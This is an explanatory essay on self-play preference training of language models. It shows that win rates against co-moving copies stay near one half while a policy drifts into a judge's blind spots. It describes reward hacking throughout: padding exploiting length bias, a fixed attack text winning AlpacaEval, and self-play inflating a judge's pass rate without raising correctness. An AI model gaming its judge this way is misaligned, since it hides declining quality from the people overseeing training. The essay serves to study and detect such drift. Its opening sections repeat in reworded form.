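# Why a win rate against copies of itself cannot show that a model is exploiting its judge

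## Self-play training with a preference judge

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers tune it toward answers that people prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a person reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Self-play preference training is a more recent variant. The model in training writes several answers to each prompt, and a second model, the judge, compares them with one another or with answers from a recent copy of the model and picks the winners. Training makes answers like the winners more likely, and the process repeats. The model's win rate in these comparisons stays near one half whether its answers get better or worse, so it is not a measure of progress.

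### Preferences and win rates

A *policy*, written π, is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *preference function* takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and returns the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that y wins the comparison. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, read this number as the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer y. They also assume that the function is *antisymmetric*:

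P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x)

One answer wins and the other loses, so their probabilities of winning add up to one. When both answers are the same response y, the two probabilities are equal, so P(y ≻ y | x) = 1/2.

A language model that chooses between "answer 1" and "answer 2" can break the rule. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) lists position bias among the known faults of such judges, along with a bias toward long answers and toward the judge's own writing. A simple fix for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. Suppose the judge gives y a 0.7 chance of winning when y comes first, and gives y′ a 0.5 chance when y′ comes first, which leaves y with 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, y scores 0.6 and y′ scores 0.4.

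The *win rate* of one policy against another averages the preference function over prompts and over the responses that each policy samples:

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x), with x from the prompts, y from π and y′ from π′

A small case makes this concrete. Take a single prompt with two possible responses, a brief answer and a padded one that adds filler to the same content. The judge picks the padded answer over the brief one with probability 0.8. Policy A pads half the time and policy B a quarter of the time. Four pairings can occur:

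| A's answer | B's answer | How often | A's chance to win | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| padded | padded | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| padded | brief | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.3000 |
| brief | padded | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.0250 |
| brief | brief | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |

The products add up to 0.575, so A beats B 57.5% of the time and B beats A 42.5% of the time. Antisymmetry holds for whole policies as well as for single responses.

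### Why some methods do without a score

Conventional RLHF uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score r. It usually relates scores to preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that y beats y′ depends only on r(y) − r(y′). Scores rank all responses from worst to best, but preferences do not always fit a single ranking. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a. No three scores can reproduce these preferences.

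Such cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them 3, 1, 2; the second 2, 3, 1; the third 1, 2, 3. For a person picked at random, response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each with probability 2/3. Voting theorists have known this pattern for centuries, and a judge trained on many people's pooled verdicts may well show it too. Tsai and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Liu and others (2025) that such cycles arise with high probability under one common family of preference models.

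It is less clear how much the extra freedom helps in practice. Munos and colleagues trained a pairwise preference model and a reward model of the same size on the same summarization data. The pairwise model agreed with human ratings about 78% of the time at its peak and the reward model about 76%, a small gain on one task. The argument from pooled preferences seems to me the stronger reason for the approach.

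## Self-play training with a preference judge

After a language model learns to predict text, developers tune it toward answers that people like better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a person comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Self-play preference training is a more recent variant. The model in training writes several answers to each prompt, and a second model, the judge, compares them with one another or with answers from a recent copy of the model and picks the winners. Training makes the winning kind of answer more likely, and the process repeats. The comparisons also yield a win rate, which looks like a measure of progress but stays near one half whether the answers get better or worse.

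### Preferences and win rates

A *policy*, written π, is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *preference function* takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and returns the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that y wins the comparison. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, read this number as the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer y. They also assume that the function is *antisymmetric*:

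P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x)

When the judge compares two answers, one wins and the other loses, so their probabilities of winning add up to one. If both answers are the same response y, these probabilities are equal, so P(y ≻ y | x) = 1/2.

A language model that chooses between "answer 1" and "answer 2" can break the rule that the chance of y beating y′ and the chance of y′ beating y add up to 1, because its choice may depend on which answer comes first. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) lists this position bias among the known faults of such judges, along with biases toward long answers and toward the judge's own writing. Position bias can be corrected by asking twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the results. If the judge gives y a 0.7 chance of winning when y comes first and a 0.5 chance when it comes second, y scores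 0.6 and y′ scores 0.4.

The *win rate* of one policy against another averages the preference function over prompts and over the responses that each policy samples:

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x), with x from the prompts, y from π and y′ from π′

Take a single prompt with two possible responses, a brief answer and a padded one that adds filler to the same content. The judge picks the padded answer over the brief one with probability 0.8. Policy A pads half the time and policy B a quarter of the time. Four pairings can occur:

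| A's answer | B's answer | How often | A's chance to win | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| padded | padded | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| padded | brief | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.3000 |
| brief | padded | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.0250 |
| brief | brief | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |

The products add up to 0.575, so A beats B 57.5% of the time and B beats A 42.5% of the time. Antisymmetry carries over from single responses to whole policies.

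### Why some methods do without a score

Conventional RLHF uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score r. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that y beats y′ depends only on r(y) − r(y′). Scores rank all responses from worst to best, but preferences do not always form such a ranking. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that no three scores can reproduce, in which a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a.

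Cycles of this kind can arise even when everyone's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three people who each rank three responses. From best to worst, the first person ranks them 3, 1, 2; the second 2, 3, 1; and the third 1, 2, 3. A randomly chosen person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability 2/3, and the same probability holds for 2 over 3 and for 3 over 1. A judge trained on the pooled verdicts of many people may well learn such a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Liu and others (2025), which finds that cycles arise with high probability under one family of preference models.

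It is less clear how much the extra freedom helps in practice. Munos and colleagues trained a pairwise preference model and a reward model of the same size on the same summarization data. The pairwise model agreed with human ratings about 78% of the time at its peak, and the reward model about 76%. That is a small gain on one task, and the argument from pooled preferences is a stronger reason to use a pairwise model.

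### The target of training

If preferences can run in a circle, "the best response" may not exist, and the methods aim at something else: a policy that no other policy beats. In symbols,

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

That is, π* is the policy with the highest win rate in its worst matchup. This win rate cannot exceed one half, because every policy ties with itself. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that some policy reaches one half if policies may randomize. So P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π. Game theorists call π* a *Nash equilibrium* of the preference game, and it is also called the minimax winner or von Neumann winner.

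In the circle of three responses, any policy that always gives the same answer loses two times in three to some rival. The equilibrium policy picks each of the three equally often and scores (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 against any of them. The padded-answer case has no circle, and the equilibrium is to pad every time.

### One round of SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, give a fairly plain version of the loop, known as SPPO. Their main runs started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The judge was PairRM, a much smaller model (0.4 billion parameters) that its makers had trained on human comparisons. One round goes like this:

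1. For each prompt, sample five responses from the current policy π_t.
2. Let the judge compare the five with one another. The average result of a response estimates P(y ≻ π_t | x), its chance to beat a typical answer from the policy.
3. Keep the response with the highest judge score and the one with the lowest.
4. Adjust the policy so that responses above one half become more likely and responses below one half less likely. A response at exactly one half should keep its probability.
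5. Start the next round from the new policy, with new prompts.

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds on about 60,000 prompts, a fresh third each time. Step 4 approximates an exact rule from the theory of repeated games:

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(s · P(y ≻ π_t | x))

Here s is the step size, and the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. (Rosset and colleagues write the same rule with a parameter that divides the win rate, so a large value there means a small step.)

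Policy B pads a quarter of the time. A padded answer beats a random answer from B with probability 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.725, and a brief answer beats one with probability 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425. The gap is 0.3, so under the rule with s = 1, the odds of padding grow by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, and the share of padded answers rises from 25% to 31%. In this example the gap is 0.3 however often the policy pads, so the odds grow by the same factor every round. After ten rounds the policy pads 87% of the time.

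Actual runs are much rougher. Wu and colleagues fit the policy by least squares so that the logarithm of π_{t+1}(y | x)/π_t(y | x) is close to s · (P(y ≻ π_t | x) − 1/2), and they set s to 1,000. For a response that wins 60% of its comparisons, the target is therefore 100, which would multiply the response's probability by e^100. One pass over the prompts at a low learning rate presumably falls far short of that.

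The guarantee also covers only the average of all the policies from the run. Wu and colleagues prove that this average approaches the equilibrium at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds, if each update can hit its target exactly. The proof does not cover the last policy, which is the one people normally keep. Munos and colleagues note that the successive policies of such methods may circle the equilibrium without settling. They prove that the last policy of their own algorithm, Nash-MD, does converge, but to the equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes distance from the starting policy, and only for policies small enough to store as a table.

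### Opponents that move with the policy

SPPO samples its contestants from the policy itself. Other methods choose the opponent differently, but in all the variants below the opponent is *co-moving*, meaning that it changes when the policy changes. The readings on a training dashboard depend on the choice of opponent. The readings in the table are derived from the definitions above, not taken from training logs. The last column shows the readings for the padding example after ten rounds.

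| Opponent | Where it occurs | What the win-rate plot tracks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Pure self-play; comparisons within an SPPO batch | The policy against itself | 0.500 |
| Last iterate | SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization, when someone compares successive rounds | The gain from one round | 0.511 |
| Moving average of past parameters | Nash-EMA | The gain over a blurred recent past | 0.525 |
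| Mixture of the current and starting policies | Nash-MD | The gain over a copy pulled back toward the start | 0.533 |

For the moving average, the example uses a plain average of the last five policies on the log-odds scale. For the mixture, it gives the starting policy a weight of one quarter. Munos and colleagues make that weight adjustable. The opponent is the current policy when the weight is zero and the fixed starting policy when it is one, in which case the same padding policy would have a win rate of 0.686.

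In SPPO, if the judge compares all five responses with one another and each response's tie with itself is counted, the win rates in a batch must average exactly one half, without even sampling noise. The dashboard can still show changes in the spread between the best and worst responses and in the fitting error.

Nash-MD and Nash-EMA train on a slightly different signal, which is P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In pure self-play, the preference part averages to zero, leaving only the penalty. A plot of the combined reward therefore falls below zero as the policy leaves its starting point, however the answers have changed.

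### The judge and the preference it stands in for

The *training judge* is the model whose verdicts the policy learns to win, and P without a label means those verdicts, as before. The *true preference*, P_true, is the comparison that training is meant to satisfy, such as the verdict of a careful and informed person or a check for correctness. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by treating PairRM as a surrogate that may be wrong, especially on responses unlike those of the starting policy.

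A *blind spot* is a kind of response that the training judge prefers but the true preference does not, so P(y ≻ y′ | x) > 1/2 while P_true(y ≻ y′ | x) ≤ 1/2. If a careful reader would pick the brief answer over the padded one seven times in ten, then padding is a blind spot. The ten rounds of arithmetic stay the same because the update rule doesn't use P_true, and the equilibrium is still to pad every time.

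Excess length is also the clearest example in real runs. Wu and colleagues also trained the same Mistral model against PairRM with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a different loss function from SPPO. Before training, the average answer was 1,676 characters long. It grew to 1,693, 2,660 and 2,760 characters over three rounds of IPO, compared with 2,163 after three rounds of SPPO. The final IPO policy scored higher than the final SPPO policy under PairRM, but lower on benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward longer text.

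That is a reasonable reading, but they did not isolate length as the cause, and PairRM does not seem to reward length everywhere. When they had it pick the best of 16 answers from the untrained model, its picks averaged 1,529 characters, slightly shorter than usual. Perhaps the bias matters mainly for the kind of long answer that the original model seldom wrote. That would fit the warning from Tang and colleagues about unfamiliar responses, which is why they argue for a penalty on distance from the starting policy. Inspecting the judge on answers the policy gives before training may miss a blind spot entirely.

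Judges also have blind spots unrelated to length. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes judges that assign a confident win to one of two responses with the same meaning, when the true preference would be a tie. SPPO then becomes unstable and its results get worse. In an extreme case from Zheng and others (2025), discussed by Tsai and colleagues, one fixed text returned for every prompt reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after the benchmark's correction for length. This benchmark uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. Zheng and others crafted the text as an attack, so the result does not show how readily ordinary training would produce something similar.

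## Why the win rate stays near one half while quality falls

A policy can exploit its judge's blind spots heavily while its self-play win rate barely changes. When both answers come from the same policy, the win rate is one half by symmetry. When the opponent is the policy's previous version, the update raises the win rate slightly above one half, whether or not the answers improve.

### A policy always ties with itself

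Draw two responses, y and y′, independently from π for the same prompt. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping their names changes nothing on average:

average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) = average of P(y′ ≻ y | x)

Antisymmetry makes the two sides add up to one, so each side is 1/2. This holds for each prompt, and therefore for the average over prompts:

P(π ≻ π) = 1/2

The proof holds for any policy π and any antisymmetric judge. Policy A from the padding example pads half the time. When it plays itself, each of the four pairings occurs a quarter of the time, and its chances of winning are 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.5. A policy that pads 1% or 99% of the time also averages 0.5, because the 0.8 and 0.2 pairings are always equally likely.

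*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) puts antisymmetry in matrix form. If P is the table of the judge's preference probabilities, P plus its transpose is a table of ones. Multiplying that table by π on both sides gives 1, and the two halves of the sum contribute equally, so the policy's win rate against itself is one half. The result extends to exchanges with many turns. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that in a symmetric game a policy playing itself expects the same return on both sides, provided both sides face the same distribution of starting positions. If one side's gain is the other's loss, that return must be zero, which corresponds to a win rate of one half.

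A self-match can still produce a win rate other than 50%, but the deviation comes from the measurement. With 1,000 independent comparisons, chance alone spreads the win rate between about 47% and 53%. Position bias can cause a larger deviation. In the earlier example, the first slot wins 60% of the time on average, so a script that always puts the tracked answer first would report 60% for a policy matched against itself. Randomizing the order brings the figure back to one half. A self-match is therefore a decent way to check the comparison script, but not the policy.

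The win rate stays near one half even with a better judge. Suppose the judge uses an answer key for arithmetic problems, picking the correct answer over a wrong one and declaring a tie otherwise. When a policy that solves 80% of the problems plays a copy of itself, each side wins 16% of the time, by being the only one correct, and the remaining 68% are ties. If the policy declines until it solves only 20%, these figures stay the same. Both players get worse together, so neither the win rate nor the share of ties distinguishes the good policy from the bad one.

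A win rate that stays at one half can still train a model, because training uses the slope of the win rate, while the dashboard plots its level. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves, for problems with a single decision, that an update built from comparisons within a group of samples follows, on average, the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. During the step only the policy changes, so its win rate against the copy can rise. After the step the copy is updated to match the policy, and the win rate returns to one half. The next step uses a new slope, measured against the new copy.

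Researchers who evolve populations of competing agents call this problem the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in place. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) warns that fitness against changing competitors does not directly show how capable an individual is. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) trains a language model on tournaments among its own answers. It therefore monitors the training reward only to confirm that the reward computation works normally, and it evaluates the model on separate tasks.

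### The win rate against the previous policy

A policy's win rate against its own previous version, called the *lagged win rate*, can differ from one half. Under the exact update rule from the previous section, it always rises above one half when the policy changes. Because this rise follows from the rule, it is not evidence of progress.

The derivation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far one distribution is from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) when y is drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are the same distribution and positive otherwise.

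Fix a prompt, and write w(y) for P(y ≻ π_t | x), the chance that y beats a typical answer from the current policy. The exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(s · w(y)) / Z

where Z is the rescaling constant. Taking logarithms gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = s · w(y) − log Z

Average both sides over responses from the new policy. The left side becomes KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t), and the average of w(y) is the lagged win rate:

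KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) = s · P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) − log Z

Then average the same equation over responses from the old policy. The left side becomes −KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}), and the average of w(y) is P(π_t ≻ π_t), which is 1/2:

−KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}) = s/2 − log Z

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log Z and leaves an exact formula:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) = 1/2 + [KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖π_{t+1})]/s

Neither divergence can be negative, so dropping the second one gives the lower bound

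P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)/s

Rosset and colleagues derive this bound differently. The exact update is the policy that maximizes P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π‖π_t)/s. Keeping π_t unchanged scores 1/2, so the maximizer must score at least 1/2.

The upper bound comes from applying the update gradually. Replace s by a dial u that turns from 0 to s, and let π_u be the policy proportional to π_t(y) · exp(u · w(y)). As u increases, the average of w under π_u rises at a rate equal to the variance of w under π_u. Since w lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, the value it takes when half the responses sit at each extreme. The average starts at 1/2 and gains at most 1/4 per unit of u, so

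P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≤ 1/2 + s/4

Both bounds still hold after averaging over prompts, so with s = 0.4, every lagged reading lies between 50% and 60%. In the exact formula, the excess over 50% measures how far the policy moved, divided by the step size. The readings would stay within the same bounds whether the judge judged quality perfectly or always picked the answer with more commas.

If the judge's preferences are circular, a policy can keep beating earlier versions of itself without improving, even by the judge's own standard. In the earlier example with three responses, a policy that moves from response 2 to response 1, then to response 3, then back to response 2 beats its predecessor two times in three at every move.

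The bounds do not usefully constrain practical training runs. Wu and colleagues set the step constant to 1,000, which makes the upper bound 250.5, though a probability can never exceed 1. The divergence in the lower bound is also divided by 1,000, so that bound guarantees almost nothing. Both bounds also assume that training reaches its target exactly, which actual training does not. Tsai and colleagues make the same point about Direct Nash Optimization, whose practical procedure differs from the exact one because it uses finite samples, ratings from a language model and filtered pairs. They add that even the exact guarantee covers only comparison with the previous iterate under the judge's preferences and does not ensure that benchmark scores rise.

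In a real run, the lagged win rate may therefore be well above one half after a large move, or below it if the fit fails. A win rate below one half is useful for debugging because it shows that the policy has become worse at satisfying the preferences it is training on. A win rate above one half does not show whether quality has improved, as the SPPO experiments illustrate. With PairRM as the judge, Wu and colleagues found that the newer model beat the older one under both SPPO and IPO. On the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, the SPPO models rose from 24.8% to 26.9% to 28.5% over three rounds, while the IPO models fell from 23.8% to 21.1% to 20.1%. AlpacaEval is an imperfect standard too, but lagged wins under the training judge did not distinguish the run that was improving on it from the run that was getting worse.

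### Thirty steps into a blind spot

A simple model shows how far win rate readings can diverge from quality. Every response is either good (G) or in the judge's blind spot (B). The training judge always prefers B to G, the true preference is always for G over B, and two responses of the same kind tie. The policy gives a B response with probability m, and its opponent does so with probability m′.

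The policy's B meets the opponent's G with probability m(1 − m′), and the policy's G meets the opponent's B with probability (1 − m)m′. The difference between these two numbers is m − m′. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rates are

- under the training judge: 1/2 + (m − m′)/2
- under the true preference: 1/2 − (m − m′)/2

Against the current policy, a B response wins with probability 1 − m/2 and a G response with probability (1 − m)/2, so the gap is 1/2 at any value of m. The exact update rule therefore adds s/2 to the log-odds of m, log(m/(1 − m)), at each step. With s = 0.4, the odds of a B response grow by a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22, every step.

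Let the policy start with 5% of its responses in the blind spot:

| Step | Share of B | Against previous policy, training judge | Against previous policy, true preference | Against starting policy, training judge | Against starting policy, true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | – | – | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 51.9% | 48.1% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| 20 | 74.2% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 84.6% | 15.4% |
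| 30 | 95.5% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 95.3% | 4.7% |

The policy went from almost always giving good answers to almost always giving bad ones, but its lagged win rate peaked at just under 52.5%. The peak came at step 15, when the policy was changing fastest, and the bounds for that step were 51.2% and 60%. By step 30 the lagged win rate was back near 50%, which looks like healthy convergence on a training plot. The policy had in a sense converged, because it had few good answers left to lose.

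The training judge's columns don't depend on the true preference. Suppose careful readers also preferred B, so the thirty steps were a real improvement. Every update would be the same, and so would every reading under the training judge. Someone who sees only those readings cannot tell the two runs apart, however many comparisons they collect.

Training software often logs a win rate against an opponent that changes only partly with the policy. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, says that its Nash-MD trainer logs the mean probability that the model's answer beats one from the mixture opponent. Suppose we compare each policy in the table with such a mixture, giving the starting policy a weight of one quarter, as in the padding example. The policy's win rate under the training judge is 54% at step 10, 61% at step 20 and 56% at step 30. It falls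 over the last ten steps, even though the policy keeps moving in the same direction, because the mixture also produces more B responses.

The same pattern appears when preferences are not all-or-nothing. Suppose the training judge picks B over G with probability 1/2 + a, and the true preference favors G over B with probability 1/2 + b. The win rate is then 1/2 + a(m − m′) under the judge and 1/2 − b(m − m′) under the true preference, and each step adds s · a to the log-odds. The padding example has a = 0.3, and the careful reader who picks the brief answer seven times in ten has b = 0.2. The padding policy that wins 68.6% against its starting version under the judge therefore wins 37.6% under the reader. The speed of the drift depends on a and not on b, so a strong bias in the judge can move the policy a long way toward B whether readers dislike B mildly or very much.

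Experiments have measured similar divergences. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play raised a judge's pass rate on mathematics problems from 0.716 to 0.938 while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20.

### Changing the opponent and the judge

A monitor can change the opponent, the judge or both. The readings at step 30 show the effect of each choice:

| | Training judge | True preference |
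|---|---|---|
| **Co-moving opponent** (previous policy) | 50.5%: looks like a run that is settling down | 49.5%: a real loss, but hard to tell from noise |
| **Frozen opponent** (starting policy) | 95.3%: looks like a large improvement | 4.7%: shows the accumulated fall |

The two columns match the distinction between a player's perceived performance and its performance on an external metric. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) illustrates with simple number games that the two can differ.

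If a monitor distrusts the flat win rate near 50% and changes only the opponent, using the starting policy instead, the win rate is 95.3%. This shows that the policy has moved a long way in a direction the training judge favors, but not whether the move was good. The result is still useful, since a policy that has hardly moved cannot have drifted far, but it can mislead an unwary reader more than the flat line does because it looks like proof of improvement.

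Testing on new prompts also leaves the judge unchanged. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for their models by win rate on prompts they had set aside, with PairRM as the judge. Such a test can catch a policy that does well only on its training prompts, but it cannot reveal a blind spot that the judge has on both sets of prompts. In the G/B example, choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate under the training judge would select step 30, the worst checkpoint.

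Only the lower right cell shows the accumulated fall plainly, and even that figure is a net result. A policy that wins 90% of its comparisons on programming prompts and 10% on medical ones scores 50% on an even mix of the two. The G/B example avoids this because its policy can change in only one direction. In a real run, the policy may become more accurate and more padded at once, and a careful reader may still prefer it overall. Splitting the comparisons by type of prompt helps separate gains on some prompts from losses on others. Readers also need to report what they dislike, as well as which answer they prefer, to reveal flaws such as padding in the answers they choose.

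### How many comparisons a true judge needs

If people or an answer key supplied the verdicts, as in the upper right cell, a policy that is getting worse would lose to its predecessor slightly more often than it won. The true lagged win rate in the example is below one half at every step, but the gap is small, which limits its use as a signal.

Suppose a monitor wants to detect a win rate that differs from one half by d. The usual standard is a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is there. When every comparison ends in a win or a loss, with ties settled by a coin flip, the number of comparisons is about

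n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.96 / d²

The 1.96 and 0.84 inside the bracket are the normal-distribution values for the false-alarm risk and the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single fair win-or-loss verdict. At the worst step of the run, the true lagged win rate is 47.5%, so d is 0.025 and the monitor needs about 3,100 comparisons. At step 30, the lagged win rate rounds to 49.5%, and using the unrounded rate, the monitor needs nearly 90,000. The test is weakest at the start, when the drift is still easy to reverse, and at the end, when the policy is at its worst.

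At step 30, about nine verdicts comparing the current policy with the starting policy are enough to detect a difference. The monitor raises an alarm if either policy wins at most one of the nine. Two equal policies would trigger the alarm 3.9% of the time, and the step-30 policy would trigger it about 93% of the time. Even at step 10, when 28% of the responses are in the blind spot, about 150 comparisons with the starting policy are enough.

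Pooling the lagged comparisons over all thirty steps still requires about 8,600 verdicts, or nearly 290 per step, because the true lagged win rate averages 48.5%. Recording ties as half a win instead of breaking them by coin flip is an easier improvement. About half of all pairings near the middle of the run are ties, so this change cuts the 3,100 verdicts needed there to roughly 1,600. A longer lag helps much more, though it brings the test closer to using a frozen opponent. The policy at step 20 wins only 27% of its comparisons against the policy at step 10, a difference that can be detected with fewer than 40 verdicts.

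The sample sizes also hold only if the verdict source matches the true preference. If it shares even part of the training judge's bias toward B, the lagged signal shrinks further and may change sign. More comparisons would reduce the sampling error without removing this bias.

### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

The convergence theorem for exact SPPO runs might seem to rule this outcome out. Under the theorem, training leads, on average, to an equilibrium policy that no other policy can beat, and it seems strange to call such a policy a failure.

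The guarantee holds for the preference function that supplies the verdicts. Munos and colleagues are explicit about this when they describe the equilibrium as a policy whose responses are preferred "as determined by the preference model". In the G/B example, consider the policy that always answers with B, so m = 1. Under the training judge its win rate against any rival is

1/2 + (1 − m′)/2

which is never below one half. The all-B policy is the judge's equilibrium, and it is the only one, because every other policy loses to it. Under the true preference the same policy's win rate is

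1/2 − (1 − m′)/2

By the true preference, the training judge's equilibrium policy loses to every policy that ever gives a good answer, and it loses every comparison with the policy that always does. It is the worst possible outcome by that preference. The theorem still holds. A run that converges as the theorem guarantees ends at this policy, while a run that does not fully converge keeps some of its good answers.

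Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly may help avoid *reward hacking*, in which a model maximizes its reward without doing what its designers intended. That is plausible when the problem comes from reducing preferences to a single score, but it does not protect against faults in the preferences themselves. In one preliminary experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model rewarded for winning pairwise comparisons learned to exploit its judge faster than the baseline did.

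Penalizing distance from the starting policy, as Nash-MD does, changes the equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* notes that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. In the G/B example, if the penalty is τ times the divergence from the starting policy, the log-odds of a B response at equilibrium exceed their starting value by 1/(2τ). If 5% of responses are in the blind spot at the start, the equilibrium share is 89% for τ = 0.1, 28% for τ = 0.25, and 12.5% for τ = 0.5. Setting τ = 0.25 gives the same policy as stopping the unpenalized run after ten steps.

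So the penalty limits the damage, but no positive, finite weight turns the damage into an improvement. The penalty limits good changes in the same way, and a monitor cannot tell from the training judge's readings which kind the penalty is limiting.

Even when a judge always recognizes the better of two answers, the style of answer that wins more often can have lower average quality, because a win rate measures how often an answer is better but not by how much. One style may win nine comparisons in ten by a small margin and lose the tenth by a very large one. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* gives a similar example with random rewards, in which updates based on comparisons favor the option with the lower average reward.

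## Comparing against opponents that do not change

The simplest alternative to a self-play win rate is to test every checkpoint against the same opponent. A lasting change in the win rate then reflects a change in the policy. Whether a higher win rate means a better policy still depends on how reliable the judge is.

### Setting up the comparison

A monitor can prepare the test before training starts:

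1. Choose several hundred prompts or more that resemble the intended use, and keep them out of training.
2. Have the opponent answer each prompt once, and store the answers.
3. Fix everything that shapes the policy's answers, including the system prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit and the number of samples per prompt.
4. At each checkpoint, have the policy answer the same prompts, and store those answers too.
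5. Have one fixed version of the judge compare each new answer with the opponent's stored answer, in both orders.

Storing the opponent's text is safer than recording only the model's name, because a vendor can change or withdraw a model. Storing the policy's answers as well lets researchers judge old checkpoints again, against another opponent or with another judge.

The settings in step 3 can matter as much as a round of training. When Wu and colleagues had PairRM pick the best of 16 answers from the Mistral model before SPPO training, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. The second and third rounds of SPPO training together added only 3.7 points.

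Reusing the prompts also makes the readings more precise. If f_i is the stored answer to prompt x_i, and y_{t,i} is the answer from checkpoint t, the reading is

W_t = average over i of P(y_{t,i} ≻ f_i | x_i)

An easy prompt or a poor stored answer raises the win rate at every checkpoint, so most of its effect cancels when the monitor subtracts one checkpoint's win rate from another's. Suppose an early checkpoint wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons and a later one wins 650. If each checkpoint answered its own fresh set of prompts, this 5-point gain would be about 2.3 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If both answered the same prompts, and the later one turned 80 losses into wins and 30 wins into losses, the same gain would be about 4.8 standard errors.

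### Which opponent to freeze

The starting policy is the obvious first choice, since the monitor already has it. Fresh answers from that policy should win about half their comparisons with its stored answers, so a first reading far from 50% reveals a fault in the setup. Later readings show the total change since training began. However, a policy may soon win nearly every comparison with its starting version, after which the plot can show little further change.

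A stronger outside model leaves more room for the win rate to rise. AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, compares models against stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo. But if the opponent is too strong, the win rate starts near zero and has little room to fall, so the comparison shows improvement well but not decline. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began with a length-corrected win rate of 6.8% against GPT-4o, and three rounds of training raised it to 18.4%.

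The result also depends on which outside model the monitor picks. Tsai and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models with ratings from GPT-4o, then repeated the runs with ratings from open models. For Llama, the repeat run kept 62% of the original gain against GPT-4o, but only 45% against the older GPT-4-0613. For Mistral, it kept 82% against GPT-4o and matched the original run against GPT-4-0613. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, a claim such as "open ratings keep most of the gain" is incomplete without the opponent's name.

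The third option is an archive of past checkpoints from the same run. It requires more comparisons, and its members all share one training history, but it can reveal cycles that comparisons with a single opponent would not show. A reasonable minimum is the starting policy plus one outside model, with a past checkpoint added to the archive periodically.

### How co-evolution research measured progress

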